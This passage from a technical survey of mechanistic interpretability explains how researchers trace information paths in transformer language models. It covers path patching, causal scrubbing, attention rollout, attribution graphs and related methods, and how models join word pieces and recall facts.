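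The S-Inhibition Heads could be passing on either of two things: the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from specially built prompts. If all names are replaced with random ones in the same places, the information about position is still right, but the information about the name is useless. If "Mary" and the first "John" trade places, the name to avoid is still right, but its position is reversed. The logit differences after each patch were:

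| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means the model gives "John" the higher probability. The six results fit the formula $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$ well, where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. So the heads carry both kinds of information, but position has more than twice the effect. It is less clear how the model encodes position, but lengthening the start of the sentence did not change the results, so the encoding probably reflects the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than a fixed place in the text.

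Researchers now routinely patch queries, keys and values separately. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) names two of these tests, "Q-patching" for where a head attends and "V-patching" for what it reads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies all three to "relay heads" in models that process both images and text. These heads pass along a pointer to the panel that the model's answer will be about. Patching their values moved the pointer in 87.5% of cases. Patching their queries left the answer unchanged in 86.9% of cases, and patching their keys did so in 99.2%.

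The same study also tests whether the heads carry a single panel or a whole list. The researchers patched in the values from another input, which normally changed the model's first answer to that input's first panel, and then hid this panel from all text tokens. If the heads carried the whole list, the model should have chosen the other panel on it, but it did so in only 8.4% of cases. In 31.9% it chose the first panel on the original input's list, and in 14.7% it chose the panel after the hidden one. This is good evidence that the heads don't carry a whole list, although these three outcomes cover only 55% of the cases.

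### Following a chain of two hops

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so some earlier head must have moved the information there. Wang and colleagues repeated the path-patching procedure with the values of the S-Inhibition Heads as the receiver, and found four heads that are active at the second "John". Two of them attend to the first "John", and the other two attend to the token after it, as an induction head would.

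This gives a chain with one hop from the first "John" (or the token after it) to the second, and another from there to the last position. To check whether both hops carry the same information, the researchers altered the position information in the outputs of the four earlier heads. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The first hop therefore supplies mostly position information, and name information must reach the S-Inhibition Heads in some other way.

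Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of complete routes from input to output. The idea is to write out the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ with residual connections, the output is

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each route. Numbering the copies gives

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

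When all four copies are the same, this is the original network. To test only the route through both layers, we set $x_3$ to the corrupted input and keep the other three clean.

In the earlier example with "animal", "spins" and "webs", this amounts to replacing $x_1$ with a corrupted vector $\tilde{x}_1$ in just one of the three terms. The vector at "webs" then changes by

$$b_{32}\,a_{21}\,(\tilde{x}_1 - x_1)\,M_1 M_2$$

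while both direct routes from "animal" to "webs" stay clean. Patching the whole vector at "animal" would have changed all three terms. In that simplified example the effects of the separate routes add up to the total, but in a real network they need not, because attention weights and MLPs respond non-linearly to their inputs.

### Predicting a new answer

A stronger test of what a vector carries is to copy it from one prompt into another and predict an answer that neither prompt would give on its own. Suppose we think the model first identifies the animal in the spider prompt and then looks up the requested number. A second prompt, "The number of wings on the animal that makes honey is", has the answer 4. We copy the vector at "honey" into the spider prompt at "webs", in a layer where we expect the model to have finished identifying the animal.

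If the vector carries only the identity of the bee, the model should now answer "6", the number of legs on a bee. If the vector already contains a finished wing count, the answer should be "4". If the model still answers "8", it probably got the spider from somewhere else or had already moved it to the last position. (Anthropic's study of the spider prompt makes a related swap that changes only selected parts of the vector.)

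Researchers call this kind of patch an interchange intervention when they use it to test a hypothesis about intermediate steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind it. The hypothesis is a simple model with named variables, here the animal and the requested property. Changing a variable in the simple model should have the same effect on the answer as swapping the matching vector in the network. The paper describes path patching as a version of this intervention that targets the connections between variables.

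Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a clear example. Their prompts each contain a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the city where it takes place. They copied the vector at the last position from one prompt into a run on another. The effect in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, depended on the layer:

- Before layer 13, the model still answered the second prompt correctly.
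- At layers 15 and 16, it applied the first prompt's request to the second prompt's story. A request for the city, inserted into a prompt about Bob in Paris, would produce "Paris".
- After layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer.

So in the middle layers, the last position holds the request but not yet the answer. The swap also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the vector represents the question's meaning and not just its wording. Across 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters, 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task showed the effect. The main exceptions were large models on a simple pattern-copying task.

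The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the patched network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find the right vectors, notes that a high score supports the hypothesis for the pairs tested but does not prove that it matches the network exactly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the score compares only final answers. Two hypotheses with different internal steps can therefore get the same score if they predict the same answers.

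An average can also hide that a hypothesis works for some inputs and fails for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes swaps between pairs drawn from 512 correctly answered prompts, then links two prompts in a network if the swap works perfectly in both directions. Groups of linked prompts show where the hypothesis holds.

### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends this idea by making every swap that a hypothesis allows in the same run. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. We can then replace the component's output for the input (5, 6, 7) with its output for (8, 0, 4), since both start with a number above 3. If a component supposedly doesn't matter, we can replace its output with the one it produces for a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model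 should perform as well with these swaps as without them.

Redwood Research tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which complete a repeated phrase by finding the token that followed it last time. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. On text where such copying tends to help, its prediction loss was 0.160. Feeding unrelated text to the induction heads raised the loss to 0.213, so the explanation had to account for the 0.053 difference.

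The first hypothesis was that the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their values only from the token to be copied, and their keys only from a first-layer head that records the previous token. When the researchers scrambled everything else, the model recovered 35% of the difference. When they tested each claim separately, it recovered 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries, so the claim about queries was the least accurate.

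The first hypothesis left out several routes. The induction heads also use the first layer's processed version of a token, and they match up to three tokens instead of one. Some first-layer heads also attend to all earlier copies of the current token. With these additions, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied the same kind of model with path patching. They measured the change in loss on each token of ordinary web text, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those above, but the pattern is similar:

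| Routes to the induction heads that stay clean | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Also those through other first-layer heads at the relevant tokens | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Also those from up to three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Also those that let one head recognise tokens likely to recur | – | – | – | 73.5% |

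The last row came from looking at the tokens where the hypothesis still failed. The standard account leaves out that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of words that have appeared before, even when the preceding word doesn't match.

A test of this kind can still accept a wrong hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish which of them a component detects. It is also unclear how high a percentage should be. One of the Redwood researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the numbers meant. The team stopped working on interpretability within months, partly because of these results. That seems a harsh response to an account that correctly identified the main mechanism, but the 35% shows that a correct outline can leave out much of what the heads do.

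### Cost and current practice

More detailed tests generally require more runs:

| Method | What one test isolates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Hops between chosen positions | One run per cut |
| Activation patching | A vector or the output of a component | One run per patch, after recording the source run |
| Path patching | A route between components | One or two runs per route, after recording both prompts |
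| Causal scrubbing | A whole hypothesis about routes and their content | Many inputs per test, growing exponentially with the hypothesis in the worst case |

Patching every position and layer of the eleven-word spider prompt in a 12-layer model takes 132 runs. Testing every route between two heads in GPT-2 small takes far more, because the model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and each sender could affect the receiver's queries, keys or values. That makes 28,512 routes, or at least 5.7 million runs with 200 prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with whole vectors in the residual stream, then moving to smaller components, and using path patching only to test how the most important components interact.

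Recent studies mostly follow this order. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) restores layer inputs, attention outputs and MLP outputs at all positions in the 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, using 160 prompt pairs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) first identifies important heads and then tests only the routes between them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* saves time by patching mainly every fifth layer.

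*APP* (2025) describes path patching as one of the most widely used ways to find the components behind a behaviour, and tries to make it faster by first pruning the model. Path patching is still hard to apply to large models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) checks its circuits in a 2-billion-parameter model because patching the 70-billion-parameter one would have taken too much computation. Variengien and Winsor could include a 70-billion-parameter model because they patched whole vectors at a single position.

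Controls have also become more specific. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models pick up an abstract rule from examples, compares each patch with two controls. One is a patch from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and the other is a patch to the same number of random heads. If the patch from the different-token prompt restores the answer just as well, the heads must be carrying something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

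*The Key Handoff* (2026) transplants information between prompts in models that combine attention with other kinds of layers, and identifies eight heads that seem to pass the transplanted information on. Inserting only the changes in those heads into an otherwise normal run nearly reproduced the transplant's effect, so in this case the heads were close to sufficient. Holding their outputs fixed during the full transplant sharply reduced the effect, so the model also depended on them.

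## Can a path be traced without intervening?

Cutting or patching paths can take thousands of runs. We can use less compute by running the model once, recording its vectors and attention weights, and calculating from this record which routes contributed to the answer. This works on any text and doesn't require a corrupted prompt. However, although the record of one run shows what each component contributed, we can't tell from it what the model would have done without that component, since another might have compensated. Our trust in such a path therefore depends on how well it agrees with the results of interventions.

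### Multiplying attention maps

An early method, attention rollout, uses nothing but attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$, then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each input token's share in each later position. This is the same as multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the products.

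Take "animal", "spins" and "webs" again, with two layers that have the same attention map. "Webs" puts weight 0.1 on "animal" and 0.9 on "spins", "spins" puts all its weight on "animal", and "animal" can attend only to itself. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.30 & 0.45 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

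The last row of $A^2$ gives "animal" a 30% share in "webs", and 22.5 percentage points of that come through "spins". Rollout therefore picks up the two-hop route that a single attention map doesn't show. But the share would still be 30% if the vector that the heads move from "animal" were close to zero, or if the second head read nothing of what the first one wrote. The calculation also leaves out the MLPs and always gives the residual stream a weight of half, whatever it holds.

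Rollout also favours early tokens in models with a causal mask. With twelve such layers instead of two, "animal" would get 99.7% of the credit only because it comes first. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and tested only encoders, which have no causal mask.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. The last layer's raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger sentiment model, with gradients as the measure of importance, rollout reached only 0.13. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the earlier paper for not testing against relevance judgements made independently of the model. A bigger gap for tracing paths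 is that replacing a word shows whether it matters but not which route its information took.

### Scoring what arrives at each position

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score the vectors that attention moves instead of the attention weights. Each vector in the network is a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$ of what was already at the position and what the heads or the MLP added. They score each part by how close it is to the sum, an idea from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022):

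$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the parts. The algorithm starts from the final vector at the last position and keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.04 in one example). It then repeats this from the other end of each edge it kept.

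Suppose a position already holds $(3, 0)$, one hop adds $(0, 2)$ and a second adds $(-1, 0)$. The sum is $(2, 2)$, and the three proximities are 1, 2 and 0. The second hop has a proximity of 0 even though it removed a third of what the position already held. The score can therefore miss hops that suppress existing content. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular source.

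Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by patching, but ran no interventions of their own. When GPT-2 small completed "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the routes consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They also included several heads that are active on almost any prompt, such as those that attend to the previous token. These heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference from prompts with three different names. They show the agreement in a plot of heads but do not report how many edges match.

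### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs divide the computation more finely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with millions of trained features. Only about a hundred are active at any one token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. With this replacement, an 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original in 50% of test cases.

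To graph a single prompt, they add the replacement's errors back in and hold the attention weights at their recorded values. The output then matches the original model exactly, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all routes between the two through attention heads and the residual stream.

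For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of the last three words of the name, through features for saying that word's first letter, to the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out because the attention weights are fixed.

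A matching output doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the model, so they also changed individual features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally went in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

### Why a head attends where it does

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If the vector at the receiving position is a sum of features $u_m$ and the vector at the source is a sum of features $v_n$, the attention score before the softmax splits into one term for each pair:

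$$q \cdot k = \sum_m \sum_n (u_m W_Q) \cdot (v_n W_K)$$

A constant term and the part of each vector that the features don't capture enter the sum in the same way. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

The addition makes the most difference when the whole task is to choose a source. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the letter in front of "1945". The earlier graph had an edge from "B" in the question to "B" in the answer, which doesn't explain why the model chose that option. The new terms show that the heads attend to that option because its tokens carry a "correct answer" feature, and that they attend to it more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice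 answer.

Kamath and colleagues tested several of these explanations by intervening. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in only these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". In another test, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" made it guess generic aunt names instead. This required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate. These selected cases don't show how often such explanations hold.

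Query-key attribution has several costs:

- It needs features for the residual stream at every layer, because Kamath and colleagues draw edges only between neighbouring layers to keep the number of routes manageable.
- Edges through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt at hand.
- The method explains a score but not the competition between scores in the softmax. To find out why a head ignored another source, a researcher still has to look through the terms by hand.
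- Information that the features fail to capture can hide a step. In the multiple-choice example, it prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had recognised the correct answer.

Two further findings suggest that neither a single head nor a single feature is always the right unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared features tied to one head with features that could move through several heads at once. The tied features usually needed two to four times as many active at a time to reproduce an attention layer equally well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a query component that responds strongly to verbs such as "is". On some of these verbs it has no causal importance, because it can affect attention only when a matching key component is active at an earlier token.

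### Signals that cause attention

ACC++ also asks why a head attends to a particular token, but works directly with the model's weights instead of trained features. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed it from the "attention-causal communication" method of Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. For a head that attends from one token to another, it works as follows:

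1. Split the matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ into pairs of directions using singular value decomposition. Each pair is a channel: the score rises or falls with how much the receiving vector has along one direction and the source vector along the other.
2. Split the vector at the receiving token into the outputs of all earlier components. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, taking into account the competition from other sources.
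4. Remove signals in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold, then do the same for the source side.
5. Trace the heads that wrote the removed signals in the same way.

The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of available sources and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. At the last token of the eleven-token spider prompt, $k = 2.5$ gives a threshold of 0.23. If the head spread its weight evenly, each source would get 0.09.

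The fourth step is a small hypothetical intervention that recalculates one head's attention but not the rest of the model, so it can't show whether the answer would change. Franco and colleagues therefore removed signals in real runs of the task with "Mary" and "John", using GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. This changed performance substantially, and much more than removing random signals did. The edits barely altered the residual stream (cosine similarity was about 0.99), so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The traced circuits also overlapped with patching circuits about as well as the earlier method's circuits did, despite being much smaller. In Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

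Because each trace covers one prompt, the method can show differences that an average would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. The same Name Mover head takes part in both groups but receives different signals. Four heads mark the correct name as the second item of a pair when it comes second, while the signals reflect more general cues about parallel structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test for interpretability, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

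Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by the order of the names, then by language. The languages share many heads, but the signals in those heads are partly specific to each language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance correlated with syntactic distance at 0.83 and with distance in the language family tree at 0.88. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Four languages make only six pairs, and those pairs share languages, so these figures are weak evidence of a general relationship.

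ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. If an MLP combined "animal", "spins" and "webs" into a representation of a spider, the trace could reach that MLP but not those three fragments.

### One rule for attention and MLPs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace through both kinds of component with the same rule. Their method, UNPACK, treats each one as a lookup that matches an input against keys and adds up the associated values:

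$$\text{output} = \phi(S)\,U$$

In attention, $S$ holds the scores of the source positions, $\phi$ is the softmax and $U$ holds the value vectors. In an MLP, $S$ holds the inputs to the neurons, $\phi$ is the non-linear function and $U$ holds the neurons' output vectors.

UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the answer's score and passes this credit backwards. Within a component, it divides the credit among the entries according to how much each contributed to the output, then passes each entry's share to the earlier components that produced that entry. For an attention head, it splits the credit equally among the queries, keys and values, so the path includes components that only influenced where the head attends. The researchers chose this equal split rather than measuring it.

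Dividing credit by contribution, rather than by attention weight alone, avoids a problem that also affects rollout. When Chen and colleagues used only the weights, the first token got the most credit on 32% of prompts in the task with two names. This never happened when they divided credit by contribution.

The calculated strength of connections was checked by removing one component's output from everything that later attention layers, or later MLPs, read. Among components in the same layer, the Spearman correlation between calculated strength and the damage from removal was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs, in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This supports the calculated strengths of connections but doesn't test whole paths.

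For paths, they used the circuit that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. They ranked the heads that feed each receiver and recorded the median rank of the best head of the expected type over 100 prompts:

| Expected connection | Route into the receiver | Rank without layer-0 heads | Rank with layer-0 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover heads | Queries | 1 | 3 |
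| Duplicate-token to S-Inhibition heads | Values | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-Inhibition heads | Values | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction heads | Keys | 3 | 7 |

The match is close and specific to the route. S-Inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the Name Mover heads' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. However, the match looks best when the ranking leaves out the first layer (layer 0), whose heads get a lot of credit on every prompt. The duplicate-token heads keep their rank in the last column only because two of them are in that layer.

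To separate the task from this background, Chen and colleagues repeated the trace on prompts in which no name occurs twice. The expected heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the inputs 30–70 percentage points less often, while layer-0 heads hardly changed. The S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, dropped by only about 15 points. The strongest heads outside the circuit dropped by up to 19 points, so the comparison doesn't clearly single out the S-Inhibition heads.

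They also compared UNPACK with information flow routes. When they zeroed input tokens in order of importance, the two methods predicted the effect on the answer almost equally well. But on prompts with three different names, information flow routes gave the third name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting itself and for predicting one of the other names, because the method's scores don't depend on which answer is being explained. UNPACK gave it 23.9% and 8.7%, respectively.

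### When one run is enough

Speed is the main reason to start with a trace. Ferrando and Voita traced 50 prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method. ACC++ finds about 154 connections per prompt in GPT-2 small, so testing only these would take less than 1% of the interventions needed to path patch every route between the model's heads.

The shortlist may leave out something important. In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier path patching had found six heads that feed one of the late MLPs. In UNPACK's ranking of that MLP's inputs, with layer 0 left out, the six heads have median ranks of 2, 7, 10, 17, 18 and 31. A researcher who tested only the top ten would miss half of them.

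A second prompt helps remove components that are active on any text, but the choice of prompt matters as much as it does in patching. Ferrando and Voita compared the same task with prompts whose first year ends in "01", which earlier researchers had used as the contrast. The important heads hardly changed, since the model still has to avoid "00". With a year ending in "00", the heads for comparing numbers became less important.

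A single run is enough to propose a path if the method tracks the relevant kind of influence and a contrasting prompt removes the background. If the answer depends on which source a head selects, the trace has to include queries and keys, which rules out rollout, information flow routes and the original attribution graphs. Knockout or patching is still needed to test whether the proposed path is necessary. Those tests should also include some connections outside the trace, because testing only the traced ones can't reveal a route that the trace missed.

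## How are the parts of a name joined and facts about it fetched?

Facts about named people and places are the best-studied case of a model combining fragments. A capable model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", although neither name alone identifies the person. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of the process. An attention head first moves "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names and recalls facts about the person. A later head moves those facts to the last position, "of".

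The MLP matters because adding up the two names isn't enough. Suppose a model gave each first name and each surname a number, and predicted "basketball" whenever the two numbers added up to more than some threshold. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both pass, their four numbers add up to more than twice the threshold. The same four numbers make up "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so at least one of these names must pass too. A single neuron can avoid this mistake by computing

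$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the name contains "Michael", $j$ is 1 if it contains "Jordan", and both are otherwise 0. The result is positive only when both are present. Real models don't need a separate neuron for every person, and it is hard to work out what they do instead. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to reverse-engineer the recall of facts at the level of neurons but did not reach a full account.

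### Joining the pieces of a word

The same problem arises within words, because the model receives many of them in pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how the 32-layer Llama 2 7B combines the pieces. They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from nonsense made by shuffling word pieces. A simple classifier given the vector at a word's last token was right 89% of the time at layer 13. With the vector at the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, which suggests that the classifier was detecting complete words and not just pieces that often occur together.

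They then split words that normally form one token, such as "cats", into several pieces ("ca" and "ts") and fed those to the model. To see what the last piece's vector represented, they looked for the closest word in the model's vocabulary. This is a variant of the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as words by applying the model's output layer to it. At layer 15, the closest word was the original in more than 80% of cases. For words with a typo, the figure was about 40%.

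Words that always take several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a word-repetition prompt. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not join the pieces of these words, or it may join them in a form that it can't read back in this artificial setting.

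Joining the parts of a name seems to take two steps. In two-token words, the second token put a lot of attention weight on the first in the first two or three layers, and up to 90% less after that. Single-token words put less weight on the preceding token at first and more later. This pattern alone is weak evidence that attention from the second token to the first matters, because the researchers did not block it.

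They did intervene on the second step, in which the MLPs retrieve the whole word. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. Such outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing them reduced the share of words that could be read from the vector at "ing" from 85% to 18%, while removing equally many random MLP outputs had little or no effect. The researchers also split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Its accuracy was 88% with no outputs removed, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed those that matched the country's name.

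Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the first step in the weights of GPT-2 small. In this model's first layer, each input vector is the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, and writing $W$ for $W_Q W_K^\top$, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

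$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top$$

The first part depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could calculate it for every token in the vocabulary without running the model. In one head, the highest-scoring tokens for "iens" are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Overall, this head's scores identified common preceding tokens with an accuracy measure of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second part, together with one of the bias terms, gives nearby tokens higher scores. A head with both effects tends to connect "Jackson" to a "Michael" just before it.

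This analysis covers one layer of one small model. It also doesn't explain how the model switches the mechanism off for words that are already complete.

### Copying the spelling or the meaning

If the last token holds the whole word, later attention heads should be able to move the word as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that seem to do this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary induction heads complete a repeated phrase one token at a time. To find heads that copy more than one token at a time, the researchers built prompts in which a string of random tokens occurs twice, each time followed by a word such as "waxwing", made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt stops after the second "w".

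They then patched one head at a time, at the token just before the second "w", into a run where the first half of the prompt was unrelated, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax". A head that only copies the next token would supply "w", so a head that already helps with "ax" may be carrying the whole word. These heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of a word. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token-copying heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

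Without its concept heads, Llama 2 7B became worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without its token-copying heads, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy a list of English words in both cases, presumably because it can do this by spelling or by meaning. With the top 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied exactly. The division between the two sets of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and for single-token words, where token-copying heads may also help with meaning.

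A patching experiment tested what the concept heads carry. It used two prompts, one for translating a word from Spanish to Italian and the other for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Copying the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second made Llama 2 7B give the first prompt's word in Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", for example, the model would output the Chinese word for "child". A similar patch to heads that represent the task changed the output language but not the word's meaning. This is good evidence that the concept heads move a word's meaning largely independently of its spelling and language.

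### Fetching a fact about the subject

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to study how a model retrieves a fact about a named subject. They tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. In each prompt, they blocked the last position from attending either to the subject, such as "Beats Music", or to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by").

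The effect of blocking the relation peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject. At these peaks, blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. In our example, "of" would first receive the information that the question is about a sport, and then the information about Jordan. The subject's peak was in the same layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later, so the model isn't simply following the order of the words.

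Some of the early effect comes from blocking the prompt's first token. When Geva and colleagues left that token unblocked, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered the probability by less than 5% instead of about 20%, but the two separate peaks remained.

To find which subject token supplies the information, they also blocked all but one of the subject tokens in GPT-2. The answer usually survived if the last subject token stayed open, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% when that token was blocked. For our prompt, the important hop should therefore start at "Jordan".

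From these and further experiments, they inferred three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token.
2. The relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's vector and bring it to the last position.

To test the first step, they read the subject's vector with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of related words rose to almost 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2. Cancelling ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The logit lens is approximate,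 particularly in early layers, but that wouldn't explain why cancelling MLP layers lowers the share so much more than cancelling attention layers.

For the third step, the researchers checked whether the vector that an attention layer adds to the last position has the final answer as its top word. It did in at least one layer for 68% of GPT-2's prompts and 77% of GPT-J's. For MLP layers, the figures were 31% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject in GPT-2 lowered the attention figure from 68% to 30%. The correct answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, so the heads don't just pass on the most prominent word there. Extraction also depended on the first step. It fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early layers, before the MLPs had added much.

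Under this account, about a third of GPT-2's answers have no clear extraction by attention, and not all the stored facts are in MLPs. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions, a head's own value and output matrices linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

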